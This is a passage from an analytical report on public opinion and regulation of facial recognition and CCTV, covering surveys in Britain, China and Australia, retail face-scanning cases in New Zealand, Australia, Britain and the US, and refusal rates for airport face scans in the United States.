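| **Westcap Estate** | 88.0% | 78.5% | 81.4% | 55.1% |
| **Area E** | 96.0% | 88.5% | 80.0% | 40.8% |
| **Area F** | 95.0% | 89.8% | 78.9% | 35.0% |
| **City Outskirts** | 93.5% | 90.8% | 78.1% | 48.6% |
| **Area B** | 95.2% | 92.9% | 81.2% | 27.1% |
| **Northern Estate** | 79.0% | 77.0% | 81.7% | 69.7% |
| **Southcap Estate** | 93.0% | 91.6% | 79.7% | 65.8% |

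The report is inconsistent about how many of the falls in support are statistically significant. Its summary lists nine falls, five of them significant, but its results table shows eleven, with six marked as significant. One of the six is a two-point fall on Northern Estate, where about 170 people answered each survey, too few to distinguish such a small change from chance. Westcap's 9.5-point fall is not marked, although about 350 people answered each survey there and chance would not normally produce a fall that large. Given the sample sizes, support clearly fell in about half the areas and changed little in the rest.

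The researchers also surveyed seven similar areas that were not getting the new cameras. They used these controls to check whether worry about crime fell because of CCTV or was falling anyway, but *Assessing the Impact of CCTV* gives no control figures for support for cameras. Support among residents with new cameras could therefore have fallen because people all over Britain were becoming less enthusiastic about cameras in those years.

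Gill and Spriggs think support fell because people became more realistic about what cameras could do. They point out that support and faith in the cameras both fell a lot in Area A and Westcap, while both fell little in Southcap. Privacy does not explain the fall in support. About 17% of people worried about civil liberties before the cameras arrived, and in most areas that share dropped by two to seven points afterwards.

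The other areas fit this explanation less well. In Area B, belief that the cameras cut crime fell by 54 points, more than anywhere else, but support fell by only two. Across the eight areas in the table, the correlation between the fall in belief and the fall in support is only about 0.15. Many people were disappointed with the cameras, but most of them still wanted to keep them.

Residents had good reason to be disappointed. Only two of the 13 CCTV systems with crime data showed a statistically significant reduction in crime compared with a control area, and other changes could explain one of those reductions. Before installation, 15% of people thought CCTV would encourage them to visit places they avoided, but only 2% to 7% later did. In Westcap and Area B, residents who knew about the cameras worried about crime more often than those who did not. Some may have taken the cameras as a sign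 that the area was worse than they had thought.

Gill, Bryan and Allen (2007) studied eight of the residential areas more closely in *Public Perceptions of CCTV in Residential Areas*. They found that having been a victim of crime in the neighborhood affected how safe people felt more than anything else they measured, including the arrival of cameras. The article's subtitle, "It Is Not As Good As We Thought It Would Be", fairly sums up how residents felt.

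Even so, managers of two of the systems found it hard to withdraw cameras. Councils could move these cameras from one trouble spot to another, but residents liked them where they were and wanted more, even though the systems did not reduce crime in the long run.

This is normalization of a limited kind. Privacy objections faded, as Kristin Laurin's work on rationalization would predict, but familiarity did not make people like the cameras more. Support started at about 90%, so it had much more room to fall than to rise. Measuring only support would have missed the drop in privacy concerns, which matters more for whether people resist.

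Public attitudes to police face cameras could develop differently from attitudes to ordinary street cameras. Passers-by rarely see an ordinary camera do anything, but they can see officers at a live facial recognition van stopping people. Arrests, which the police publicize, might keep up faith in the technology. But face cameras can also lead officers to stop the wrong person, which a passive street camera can't do.

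### South Wales

South Wales has one of the longest records of live facial recognition in Britain. According to the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *A Sociotechnical Audit* (2022), South Wales Police ran trials from 2017 to 2019, the period at issue in the case that Ed Bridges won in 2020. Biometric Update's *UK police claim study support to resume live facial recognition deployments* reports that the force then paused its live cameras and announced their return in 2023, after the National Physical Laboratory had tested the software. In 2025 the force put cameras across central Cardiff that Big Brother Watch's *Facial recognition in your city centre* (2025) calls "semi-permanent". The campaign group counted 160,000 faces scanned and no arrests.

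For its January 2025 survey, *Public attitudes to police use of facial recognition technology*, the Home Office recruited extra respondents in South Wales because the local force is a leading user. About 290 of the 3,920 respondents lived in Wales and about 790 in London. The Home Office published only headline findings, with no regional results, and promised fuller analysis. The margin of error for Wales would be about six points, so regional results would clearly show only a large difference between Wales and the rest of the country.

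The closest available comparison is the ICO's survey a month later, which included at least 500 people from each UK nation. In each nation, between 60% and 64% of respondents were comfortable with police facial recognition, so people in Wales were about as comfortable as people in Northern Ireland or Scotland, where police were not using live cameras.

In Wales, 40% of people were very comfortable with police using the technology to find suspects at large events, compared with 34% in England and 33% in Scotland. The ICO report suggests that people in Wales may be more comfortable because police there already scan crowds at such events. That is possible, but a six-point gap on one question could easily be chance, and the researchers found no consistent pattern when they compared the four nations on several uses. People in Wales were also no more convinced of the technology's accuracy. Only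 13% strongly agreed that it was accurate, compared with 20% in Northern Ireland.

The Welsh were more aware of the cameras, however. About 80% expected police to be scanning faces at large events, compared with 73% in England. Some participants in a Welsh focus group had seen the technology at football games or read about its use there. Police use had therefore raised awareness more clearly than it had changed opinions.

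National figures for Wales also include many people who live far from Cardiff, and people who live in a scanned area may not notice the cameras. In the Home Office survey of England and Wales, only 422 people had seen or heard of police using facial recognition in their own area. Nearly half of them had come across it on social media, and 29% mentioned police vans (about 120 people, or 3% of the full sample). A poll that groups people by where they live will therefore count many people as exposed who have never knowingly encountered a face camera, which will make any real effect of exposure look smaller than it is.

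### London

The Metropolitan Police held ten trial deployments between 2016 and 2019, and its vans now scan millions of faces a year. Two polls from 2026 had different results on whether this has made Londoners more accepting of the cameras.

Ipsos (2026) surveyed 970 adults in England and Wales in February, including 145 in London and 54 in Wales.

| | London | Wales | England and Wales |
|---|---|---|---|
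| **Had heard a great deal or a fair amount about police facial recognition** | 73% | 51% | 52% |
| **Support police use** | 65% | 55% | 57% |
| **Support 40 new live scanning vans** | 71% | 54% | 64% |
| **Would feel safer with vans on their high street** | 62% | 44% | 54% |
| **Put ordinary people's privacy ahead of catching more criminals** | 32% | 22% | 24% |

Londoners were the most supportive and the best informed, but also the most likely to put privacy first. The margin of error for London is about eight points, and its lead in support for police use and for the vans was statistically significant only against the rest of southern England. The figures for Wales have a margin of about 13 points, which makes them nearly useless. If they were reliable, they would count against the idea that long exposure raises support, since South Wales has had the cameras about as long as London.

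London's younger population does not explain its higher support, because people under 35 were less supportive than people over 55. Its higher incomes may contribute, since 67% of people earning £55,000 or more supported police use. Londoners may also be more supportive because they see more crime that they want the police to deal with, whether or not a van has ever scanned them.

A 2026 Opinium poll for the face-verification firm Face Int found no such gap. It found that 70% of Londoners supported some police use, compared with 73% of people nationwide (Jaffer, 2026, *'Orwellian mass surveillance'*). In London, 72% wanted the public to have a say in how the technology is used, and two-thirds worried that errors could lead to the arrest of innocent people. Support for police use in London is therefore somewhere between average and moderately high, and demand for limits is strong.

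In an earlier survey of Londoners by Ben Bradford, Julia Yesberg and colleagues, just under 60% found live scanning acceptable, while 71% of people in the Ipsos poll supported the vans. The difference may not reflect a change in opinion, because Ipsos told people that the vans would go to town centers and high-crime areas to identify wanted criminals, and wording like that can move answers by more than 11 points.

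### Croydon

The best opportunity for a proper test came in October 2025, when the Metropolitan Police attached live facial recognition cameras to lampposts and other street structures in Croydon for six months. *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot*, a police press release, reports more than 170 arrests and a 10.5% fall in local crime compared with the same months a year earlier. The street-camera study shows that a fall like this means little without a comparison area, because crime may have been falling elsewhere too.

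Nobody seems to have surveyed a representative sample of residents before the cameras went up and again afterwards. The police said they chose Croydon partly because of "local support", which Inside Croydon's *Met claims 103 arrests during facial recognition camera trial* (2026) disputes. In January the borough's mayor, Jason Perry, wrote in Croydon Council's *Mayor Perry listening to Croydon* (2026) that residents had told the council they supported the technology, but he cited no survey. Computer Weekly reported that the police also held sessions to explain the system to residents and councillors, though people who attend such meetings are rarely typical.

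National averages are a poor guide to Croydon, where Black people make up 22.6% of residents, compared with 13.5% across London. In the ICO's survey, 70% of Black men but only 40% of Black women were comfortable with police facial recognition, although the groups were small. In July 2026 the London Assembly backed lawful and transparent use, but also called for letters asking every borough council whether it supports the cameras (London Assembly, 2026, *Mayor should gauge London Boroughs' support for Live Facial Recognition*). The answers would show the views of local politicians, which may differ from those of residents.

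A good study would have been expensive. Researchers would have needed to survey Croydon and a similar borough without fixed cameras, before and after Croydon's were installed, and compare the two changes. Detecting a five-point effect reliably would have taken about 3,000 people in each of the four surveys, or 12,000 in all, while 750 in each would have been enough for a ten-point effect. Croydon's residents may also have made up their minds before the first fixed camera went up, because it was already one of the areas of London where police used live facial recognition most.

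### China

Chinese cities use facial recognition in far more places than British cities do, and Chinese respondents were the most accepting in the 2019 survey by Genia Kostka and colleagues. But within China, frequent public exposure had no clear link with acceptance, and in Germany it was linked to lower acceptance. If living with the cameras made Chinese people accept them, one would expect Chinese respondents with frequent exposure to be more accepting than those with less.

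People could accept facial recognition and still have reservations about it. Also in 2019, the Nandu Personal Information Protection Research Center, which belongs to a Chinese newspaper group, surveyed about 6,100 people. About 83% wanted more control over their face data, and 75% preferred a traditional alternative to a face scan. In Kostka's survey, 67% accepted facial recognition in general, so if both surveys reflect the same public, at least 42% of people accepted it but would still rather use something else. A 2020 survey of more than 20,000 people found that over 90% had used the technology and about 60% thought organizations were tending to abuse it.

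Some people took their complaints to court. Guo Bing, a law academic, bought an annual pass to a wildlife park in Hangzhou in 2019 and sued after the park replaced its fingerprint check with a face scan. In 2020 a court ordered the park to delete his face data and pay him 1,038 yuan, about $160. In 2021 an appeal court ordered it to delete his fingerprint data too, but rejected his wider claims. Later that year China's Supreme People's Court told judges to support residents who object when a housing compound makes face scans the only way in.

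National rules on facial recognition followed in June 2025. Organizations can no longer make a face scan the only way to verify someone's identity if another method would serve the same purpose, and they can't put facial recognition devices in private spaces such as hotel rooms and public toilets. Cameras in public places must be necessary for public security and have clear signs. When a business or landlord asks for a face scan, people now have the alternative that 75% had wanted six years earlier, but the rules don't let them opt out of police cameras.

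The complaints that reach Chinese courts and newspapers are mostly about businesses and landlords, which people can criticize more safely than the police. That raises doubts about whether people answer survey questions about the government freely. Robinson and Tannenberg (2019), in *Self-Censorship of Regime Support in Authoritarian States*, tested this with list experiments, in which one group sees a list of harmless statements and another sees the same list with a sensitive one added. Everyone reports only how many statements they agree with, so the difference between the groups' averages shows what share of people agree with the sensitive statement without exposing anyone. Support for the regime was about 25 percentage points lower with this method than when the researchers asked directly.

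If Chinese respondents overstated their acceptance of government facial recognition by as much, true acceptance in 2019 would have been about 26% rather than 51%, lower than the 37% in the United States. The overstatement is probably smaller, since a question about cameras is less dangerous to answer honestly than one about the regime. But even a 15-point overstatement would put China about level with the US.

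People can also answer honestly without knowing what the technology does. China's social credit systems score or blacklist people and companies. In *Information Control and Public Support for Social Credit Systems in China*, Xu, Kostka and Cao (2022) told some of 750 college students how the government could use these systems for repression, and support dropped significantly. Telling students that the systems help to keep order did not raise support, perhaps because they had already heard this from state media.

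## How have shoppers and regulators responded to face scanning in stores?

Businesses outside China have also drawn complaints about face scanning, and regulators in several countries have had to decide whether a store may scan everyone who enters to find the few people it wants to keep out. Regulators in New Zealand, Australia and Britain now allow this under some conditions, largely because retailers can point to theft and violence against staff. Shoppers seem harder to persuade. In repeated surveys by Australia's privacy regulator, people have become more comfortable with unlocking a phone by face but no more comfortable with store cameras.

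### New Zealand's supermarket trial

Foodstuffs North Island, which franchises more than 300 grocery stores, tested live facial recognition in 25 supermarkets from 8 February to 7 September 2024. New Zealand's Privacy Commissioner, Michael Webster, had recommended a trial, and he monitored it to see whether the system complied with privacy law and reduced serious crime more than less intrusive measures would.

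Foodstuffs North Island's *Facial Recognition Technology Privacy Impact Assessment Report* (2026) sets out the company's current rules. Each store keeps its own watchlist and does not share it. Staff can add people they reasonably believe have assaulted or threatened someone, damaged property or stolen high-value goods, as well as their accomplices, but nobody under 18. Two trained employees must approve each new entry, and two must confirm each alert before anyone acts on it. The system deletes unmatched faces within 60 seconds, and stores post large signs about the cameras at their entrances in English and Māori.

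During the trial the cameras made 225,972,004 scans and raised 1,742 alerts, of which staff confirmed 1,208, leaving 31% unconfirmed, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *FRT Inquiry* (2025). The cameras averaged about 42,000 scans per store per day, far more than the number of customers a supermarket serves, so they must have scanned most visitors many times. There was one unconfirmed alert per 423,000 scans, but the rate per visit was higher.

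Staff checked the alerts and dismissed most of the doubtful ones before approaching a shopper. But they still approached the wrong person nine times and asked two of those people to leave, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. In December 2024, a woman wrongly thrown out of a Rotorua supermarket took her case to the Human Rights Review Tribunal, claiming that the technology was discriminatory.

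An independent evaluator estimated that the cameras cut serious harmful behavior, such as assaults and threats, by 16% during the trial. That meant about 115 fewer incidents, which is four or five per store over seven months, or one for every two million scans. The evaluator estimated that by July 2026 the cameras had prevented 369 incidents in total, a 13% reduction, and that shoplifting had fallen by 23%. The percentage reduction in theft was therefore nearly twice the reduction in violence, although the company publicly justifies the cameras mainly as a way to reduce violence.

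Webster found that the trial had complied with the Privacy Act. He thought the intrusion was high because the cameras collected every visitor's face, but that the safeguards reduced it to an acceptable level. He also urged caution because the software came from overseas and lacked training data for New Zealand's population, so he couldn't be sure it treated Māori and Pacific people fairly.

The Privacy Commissioner's approval covered only the trial, and his office listed improvements Foodstuffs would have to make before using the cameras permanently or in more stores. Foodstuffs later raised the score needed for a match from 90% to 93%, slightly above the 92.5% he had recommended. The separate Foodstuffs company in the South Island cited the northern results to justify its own trial, according to Biometric Update.

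### Bunnings and Kmart in Australia

Bunnings, an Australian hardware chain, used facial recognition in 62 stores at various times between 2018 and 2021. Its software compared every visitor's face with a database of people the company considered high-risk. In November 2024 Australia's Privacy Commissioner, Carly Kind, ruled that this broke the Privacy Act. Customers had not consented, and many did not know about the scanning because the signs were unclear and sometimes missing, according to Monash University's *Bunnings decision may open door to facial recognition surveillance free-for-all*.

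In February 2026 the Administrative Review Tribunal reversed the most important part of the ruling. Australian law normally requires consent for collecting face data, but the tribunal held that Bunnings qualified for an exception because it had evidence of repeated violence, threats and serious theft, as the law firm Gadens explains. The tribunal also considered the stores' size and layout, and that they sell axes, screwdrivers and drills, which an attacker could use as weapons.

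The tribunal allowed Bunnings to scan customers without their consent, but agreed with Kind that the company had not properly told them about the cameras, as it was required to, and had lacked suitable policies. Bunnings had also not carried out a formal, documented risk assessment, according to the National Law Review's *Mixed Blessings* (2026).

Kind did not appeal. In a statement from the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), she told retailers to treat the decision as "a useful case study, rather than a green light". Critics fear that retailers will take it as a green light anyway, since most large chains can document some theft and abuse. According to Vimal (2026), the press revealed in August 2026 that the supermarket chains Coles and Woolworths had run preliminary trials, though neither had decided on a wider rollout.

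Kmart's case may show how far the exception reaches. Kind ruled against the department store chain in August 2025, and the tribunal will hear its challenge in early 2027, according to the OAIC. If the Bunnings decision depended on violence, Kmart has a harder case, because it used the technology against refund fraud, which costs a store money but does not usually endanger staff.

### Britain's shared watchlists

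A mistaken watchlist entry affects a shopper in one store in New Zealand, but in Britain it can affect them in other chains too, because many shops use Facewatch, a security company with a shared national watchlist. Subscribers get an alert when someone reported by another business walks in. Store staff upload the reports and need only a reasonable suspicion, not a police report or a conviction. According to a 2022 legal complaint cited in SmarterArticles' *Facial Recognition in Shops* (2026), an entry could trigger alerts in subscribing shops up to eight miles away in London and 46 miles away in very rural areas.

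Big Brother Watch complained to the ICO about Facewatch and the Southern Co-op supermarkets, objecting to "secret watch-lists with no due process", according to Fortune (2022). Southern Co-op replied that it took its responsibilities extremely seriously.

When the ICO closed its investigation of Facewatch in March 2023, both sides claimed victory. According to the closure letter (ICO, 2023), the regulator had told the company a year earlier that it had breached eight provisions of data protection law, including those on fairness and criminal records. The ICO welcomed the changes Facewatch had made or promised and decided to take no action. Big Brother Watch called the findings a vindication, while Facewatch's supporters presented the company as compliant, as in Police Professional's *Facewatch facial recognition system fully compliant with data protection legislation, says ICO*. The letter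 doesn't fully support either reading, because the ICO found breaches but accepted the company's remedies.

Store scanning has since spread. Nearly 400 British shops used Facewatch in 2023. In July 2026 the supermarket chain Sainsbury's used it in 55 stores and planned to add up to 150 more before Christmas, according to Retail Gazette's *Sainsbury's ramps up facial recognition rollout to tackle shoplifting* (2026). Tesco, the largest British supermarket chain, plans to use retrospective facial recognition in about 3,000 stores, according to Big Brother Watch's *Tesco to use non-live facial recognition in over 3,000 shops* (2026). Facewatch also intends to alert the police within about four seconds when certain people enter a shop, according to Stan's *Facewatch will alert UK police in seconds when you're flagged* (2026).

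Shops have ejected innocent people for several reasons, including software that matched the wrong face. Sainsbury's suspended facial recognition at one London store in August 2026 after the system misidentified a customer, Matt Arnold, as a shoplifter, according to the OECD's *Sainsbury's Suspends Facial Recognition AI After Wrongful Shoplifting Accusation* (2026).

In other cases the software recognizes the right person, but the accusation is false. In April 2025 staff at a B&M discount store in Cardiff told Byron Long, 66, that he was barred for stealing £75 of goods on an earlier visit. He had bought a £7 packet of cat treats on that visit, and the store's video confirmed that he paid. The ICO opened an investigation into B&M in early 2026, as Shipton (2026) reported in *Information Commissioner probes facial recognition case*.

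Staff can also confront the wrong person when an alert is correct. At a Sainsbury's in south London, the system flagged someone else, but employees approached Warren Rajah and made him leave. He had to send Facewatch his passport and a photograph to confirm that he was not on the watchlist.

Facewatch advertises 99.98% accuracy, but it judges the matches itself, and the figure covers only the software's errors, so a false accusation like the one against Long would not lower it. A former security guard has alleged that some shops added innocent people for "malicious reasons", according to Big Brother Watch's *Innocent people are being wrongly placed on facial recognition watchlists* (2026). The group had heard from 21 wrongly flagged people in a year. The true number is probably higher, because many people would not think to contact a campaign group, but 21 complaints can't show how often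 alerts are wrong.

After a Home Bargains store wrongly ejected him, one man said he was afraid to go into shops, according to TechRadar's *'Shaking from head to toe'*.

### Rite Aid in the United States

American regulators imposed the toughest penalty in these cases on Rite Aid, the pharmacy chain whose staff searched an 11-year-old girl after a false match. In December 2023 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, barred the company for five years from using facial recognition for surveillance. The commission alleged that Rite Aid had used it in hundreds of stores without telling customers, had not tested its accuracy, and had filled its watchlist with poor-quality images. It also alleged that false alerts were more common in stores in mainly Black and Asian neighborhoods. Rite Aid disputed the allegations and pointed out that it had stopped using the system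 years earlier.

The commission acted against the way one company had run its system, but did not ban face scanning in all shops. Similarly, the Australian tribunal faulted Bunnings for its signs and policies but allowed the cameras. Neither body had to decide whether the public accepted face scanning.

### Whether theft and violence changed the argument

Retailers describe store cameras as a tool against a small group of repeat offenders. Foodstuffs reports that repeat offenders committed 47% of all recorded crime incidents in its stores from 2023 to 2025, and 58% in the stores with facial recognition. Across all its stores, it recorded 7,257 harmful events in 2025, such as assaults, threats and robberies, up 5.9% in a year. The company had tried more guards, more training, better layouts and fog cannons, but guards forget faces and change shifts, and the other measures could not identify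 a returning offender at the door. Foodstuffs also has a legal duty to keep its workplace safe, and says the police do not attend thefts worth less than NZ$1,000.

This argument has influenced regulators. Requiring consent from everyone scanned would make cameras at the door unworkable, because staff would have to ask each shopper before the camera saw them. Retailers can instead use evidence of violence to argue that scanning is necessary and proportionate, which is how Bunnings won its main point. In April 2025 the ICO likewise said that retailers have a legitimate interest in using facial recognition to prevent crimes such as shoplifting, according to Biometric Update's *Privacy regulators weigh in as retailers turn to FRT to fight shoplifting*.

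Critics accept that violence is a problem but argue that scanning every customer is too broad a response. They also object that the shop both accuses people and judges them, without telling them they are on its list. The New Zealand rules address some of these objections by keeping lists within one store and requiring two people to approve each entry, but the shop still decides who is listed.

How much crime the cameras prevent is also disputed. Sainsbury's claims a 46% fall in logged incidents, and SC Media's *Sainsbury's expands facial recognition use to combat shoplifting* (2026) reports the retailer's claim that 90% of the people its system identified did not come back. If Sainsbury's installed cameras first in stores where crime was unusually high, some of the fall would probably have happened anyway. The people who stayed away may be stealing elsewhere, and if Sainsbury's uses the same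 cameras to count returns, it counts anyone the software misses as having stayed away.

The independent estimates from New Zealand, 13% for serious harm and 23% for shoplifting, are more believable than the British claims and well below them. Even at these lower figures, shop workers may have avoided hundreds of assaults and threats. But an alert only warns staff, who must then decide whether to confront someone with a history of violence. Webster raised this concern while still evaluating the trial, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner.

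### Did shoppers come round?

Australia has the most useful evidence on public opinion. The OAIC's *Australian Community Attitudes to Privacy Survey 2026* (2026) covered 1,504 adults from a randomly recruited panel in March 2026, a few weeks after the Bunnings decision. It repeated several questions that 1,653 people had answered in 2023.

| Share comfortable with each use of biometrics | 2020 | 2023 | 2026 |
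|---|---|---|---|
| **Personal devices, such as unlocking a phone** | 39% | 55% | 61% |
| **Police, for public safety** | – | 60% | 57% |
| **Stores excluding customers for past behavior** | – | 40% | 39% |
| **Verifying identity for business services** | – | 36% | 27% |
| **Stores recognizing customers to recommend products** | – | 19% | 11% |
| **Shopping centers targeting advertisements** | – | 17% | 9% |

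Between samples of this size, chance would normally produce a difference of up to about 3.5 points. By that standard, comfort with personal devices rose, the figures for police and for excluding customers stayed about the same, and comfort with the three commercial uses at the bottom of the table fell. The figure for business services fell even though it concerns one-to-one verification, as face unlock does. If experience with phones made people more comfortable with verification in general, this figure should have risen.

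The poll could still have missed a small spillover, because comfort with personal devices rose only six points after 2023, and any resulting effect would be too small for a poll of this size to detect.

The survey also cannot show how people react to living with store cameras. Bunnings had switched its system off by 2023, so most of what Australians learned about store scanning in these years probably came from news of the legal dispute. That news may help explain the rise from 27% to 45% in the share of people who named facial recognition as one of the biggest privacy risks. But people also named every other risk on the list more often, so some of the rise reflects growing worry about privacy in general.

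Resignation also grew. In 2026, 58% agreed that they had no choice but to accept what a service does with their data, up from 50% in 2023. Only 20% felt in control of their data privacy, down from 32%.

Industry groups commissioned a poll of 2,021 Australian voters in October 2025 and released it a few weeks after the Bunnings decision. The results were more favorable to the technology. According to Biometric Update, 86% thought facial recognition would help police identify and prosecute offenders, and more than 75% thought it would make retail workers feel safer. These questions were about whether the cameras would work, while the OAIC asked whether people were comfortable with them. In the OAIC survey, 35% were uncomfortable with stores using biometrics to exclude customers. If both polls reflect the same public, at least 21% of Australians think the technology would help the police but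 are uncomfortable with that use of it.

In New Zealand, nearly half of people surveyed were concerned about stores using facial recognition, and about 80% wanted to be able to have their data deleted, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition deployments must factor in risk v. reward*. These figures date from when the country's biometrics code was still a draft, and a single survey can't show whether the Foodstuffs trial changed anyone's mind. In Britain, the spread of Facewatch is better evidence of retailers' demand for the technology than of shoppers' opinions about it.

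### Trust in shops and trust in police

Surveys agree more about police ranking above businesses in public trust and comfort than about the size of the gap. In the Australian survey, 66% considered the police trustworthy with biometric information, 53 points more than the 13% who said the same of businesses. The figure for businesses was 24% in 2023. When the questions named a purpose, comfort with police use for public safety was only 18 points higher than comfort with store use to exclude customers.

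The word "businesses" probably accounts for much of the difference. It covers advertisers, data sellers and social media companies as well as supermarkets, so people who distrust targeted advertising may give a low rating without thinking about shoplifters. Stores also get lower ratings when a survey asks about tracking customers instead of catching shoplifters, as the 2019 British question about supermarkets did.

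People can be more comfortable with face scanning by stores than by police if the police have a weaker reason for it. In Matthew Kugler's American surveys, comfort with stores spotting known shoplifters was about 18 points higher than comfort with authorities fining jaywalkers. When both are looking for criminals, people have practical reasons to be more comfortable with police. Courts and public watchdogs oversee the police, while a shop profits from its own system and can bar someone on an employee's word.

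New Zealand may be an exception to the usual ranking. Nicholas Dynon, a New Zealand security specialist, describes police use of facial recognition as particularly unpopular there, where people are less familiar with it than in the United States. The police had ruled out live scanning in all but rare and extreme circumstances because they thought its overall risks outweighed its benefits. New Zealanders had therefore heard their police argue against live scanning, while forces in England and Wales were promoting it to the public.

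## Do people avoid or refuse face scans when they can?

People can object to face scans in a poll without consequence, so it helps to compare their answers with what they do. The best data come from American airports, where US citizens can refuse a face scan and have someone check their documents instead. Fewer than three in 1,000 refuse. Most travelers may not mind the scan, but some may not know they can refuse, and others may expect trouble if they try.

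### Who can say no

Two federal agencies scan faces at American airports. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) runs the security checkpoints, and Customs and Border Protection (CBP) inspects people who enter or leave the country. At a standard checkpoint, a camera compares the traveler's face with the photograph on their ID, which is one-to-one verification. At boarding gates for international flights, the software looks for the traveler's face among photographs of the people expected on the flight, which is one-to-many identification with a very short list.

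The checkpoint cameras are now in more than 250 airports, according to AARP, an organization for older Americans. The TSA promises in *Facial Recognition Technology* that any traveler may decline the photo "without recourse" and have an officer verify their identity another way. The TSA could change this policy, but a bill backed by three Republican and three Democratic senators would make the right to refuse law and forbid penalties for refusing. Elliott (2026) reports in *Americans are tearing down surveillance cameras. Why not at the airport?* that the bill came off a Senate committee's agenda after airlines objected and had not moved by late August 2026.

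Foreign nationals have no such choice at the border. Under a rule in force since 26 December 2025, CBP can photograph all of them on entry and exit, including permanent residents and the previously exempt children under 14 and people over 79, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *CBP issues rule to collect facial images and biometric information of noncitizens*. Those who refuse on departure may be violating the terms of their entry. The government deletes photographs of citizens within 12 hours but keeps those of noncitizens for up to 75 years, according to Identity Week's *DHS issues final rule to expand biometric entry/exit*. Because foreign visitors can't opt out, their compliance doesn't show whether they accept the scan.

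### How many refuse

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which oversees both agencies, needed a refusal rate to estimate the costs of the new rule. DHS's *Collection of Biometric Data From Aliens Upon Entry to and Departure* (2020) based its rate on a TSA test from summer 2019. Members of the public objected that the rate was too low, so CBP measured it again and published the results with the final rule in the Federal Register (2025).

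| Where | Source of the figure | Share who refused |
|---|---|---|
| **TSA checkpoint at one airport** | Two days in summer 2019, more than 13,000 travelers | 0.18% |
| **Boarding a flight abroad** | CBP study, 22 August to 1 September 2021 | 0.28% |
| **Arriving by air** | CBP records of US citizens | 0.13% |
| **Arriving on foot at a land border** | CBP records of US citizens | 0.21% |

The 2019 figure represents only about 23 people. Chance could have produced anything from about 0.11% to 0.27%, so the higher figure from 2021 doesn't show that refusal was growing. Airlines usually operate the cameras at boarding gates, so the 2021 rate is the best available guide to what their staff see.

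Even a refusal rate of 0.28% would have meant about 176,000 refusals in 2024 if CBP had scanned the 63 million departing citizens that DHS once forecast for that year.

These counts come from the government and include only refusals that staff noticed. A traveler who was about to object but was photographed first counts as a participant.

### Did travelers know they could refuse?

Marketplace's *Travelers aren't big fans of TSA's facial recognition program, report finds* (August 2025) reported that 74% of surveyed travelers did not know they could opt out. If the same were true of all travelers, only about a quarter would know they could refuse, and the rates above would greatly understate how many people object.

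*Comply to Fly?* (Buolamwini, Raman and Dean, 2025) analyzed 420 accounts of TSA checkpoints at 91 airports between March 2024 and June 2025. In the survey, 74% said they had received no clear information about the program at the airport, but many of them knew their rights from elsewhere. Only 95 of the 420 (23%) mentioned being unaware that they could refuse.

That 23% doesn't represent the public either, because the accounts came from volunteers in a campaign by the Algorithmic Justice League, an advocacy group that wants the TSA to stop using facial recognition. The campaign told travelers about their right to refuse and asked them to report what happened. Of the 411 who said whether they had asked to opt out, 237 (58%) had, about 200 times the rate CBP found at boarding gates.

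The volunteers' answers are more useful for explaining why people who dislike the scans go along with them. Of the 174 who did not ask to opt out, 83 did not know they could, 48 were scanned before they had a chance to speak, and 35 were uncomfortable asking or feared the consequences. The other eight gave none of these reasons.

More than half of all respondents saw no sign about opting out, and only four said that an officer had asked for their consent. Buolamwini and colleagues compared these accounts with those from the program's trial period and found that signs and information had improved, but that officers were no more likely to tell people they could opt out.

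In May 2025, staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, similarly reported that travelers must know they can opt out and have a real opportunity to do so. According to Biometric Update's *Oversight report fuels urgency of congressional push for TSA biometrics reform*, a TSA agent had wrongly told Senator Jeff Merkley that opting out would cause delays.

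The board also counted 97 complaints to the TSA about facial recognition between May 2023 and February 2024, when the agency was receiving about 2,000 reports a day on all subjects. The TSA's complaint system had no category for facial recognition, so the low count is weak evidence of public indifference.

### From refusal to objection

A refusal rate is the product of three shares: the share of travelers who would rather not have their face scanned, the share of those objectors who know in time that they can refuse, and the share of those informed objectors who do refuse.

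Suppose 1% of travelers refused a face scan, but only a quarter of all travelers knew they could. If the rest would have behaved the same way, 4% would have refused had everyone known. If half of the informed objectors also kept quiet to avoid a delay or an argument, the share who objected was 8%. The table shows the same calculation for the 0.28% who refused at boarding gates.

| Objectors who know they can refuse | Informed objectors who do refuse | Share of travelers who object |
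|---|---|---|
| All | All | 0.28% |
| A quarter | All | 1.1% |
| A quarter | Half | 2.2% |
| One in ten | One in ten | 28% |

The same observed rate is thus compatible with almost no objection or with objection by more than a quarter of travelers.

The campaign's accounts give a rough idea of the size of the correction. If all 166 people who did not know they could opt out, had no chance to or were afraid to had asked, requests would have risen from 237 to 403, a factor of 1.7. The factor for the public is probably larger, because most travelers have never heard from the campaign.

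In the TSA's 2019 test, signs made clear that the scan was optional, and agents asked travelers whether they wanted to opt out. Only 0.18% did. Lack of information can't explain a rate that low, so either very few travelers objected or most of those who did would not say so to an agent while others waited in line behind them.

The share of objectors who refused depends on who counts as an objector. In an Ipsos poll for the U.S. Travel Association, an industry group, 78% supported the TSA's use of biometrics and 4% said they were concerned about their privacy when flying, according to Biometric Update's *Airport biometrics one thing most Americans agree on*. If only the 4% count as objectors, about one in 22 of them refused when an agent asked. If everyone outside the 78% counts, fewer than one in 100 did. Both estimates assume that the travelers in the test resembled the people polled.

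People's answers to hypothetical questions differ even more from their behavior. In Matthew Kugler's American survey, a quarter of respondents chose an officer over a face scan at customs even when the line for the officer would take 25 minutes. In practice, 0.13% of US citizens arriving by air opt out. The survey asked people to choose between the two, while at the border the scan goes ahead unless the traveler speaks up. Some of the quarter probably have only a mild preference for an officer and would not ask for one after a long flight.

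### What refusing costs and what it achieves

Of the 237 campaign volunteers who asked to opt out of the TSA's photo, 195 succeeded, 29 failed and 13 were unsure. Among the 192 who described how officers treated them, 130 reported bad treatment. Officers gave 23 people false information, for example that the scan was mandatory or that refusing would put them on a list. After opting out, 27 faced extra manual screening, which contributed to one missed flight, although the TSA says that declining the photo takes no longer and that nobody loses their place in line.

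People who have had a bad experience are more likely to fill in a campaign's form, so these figures overstate how often refusing goes wrong. One traveler in Las Vegas told the officer, "I would like to opt out please," and the officer said that was fine and checked the license by hand. But travelers who have never tried to opt out can't know how the officer will respond, and 30 volunteers mentioned the length of the line or the fear of missing a flight.

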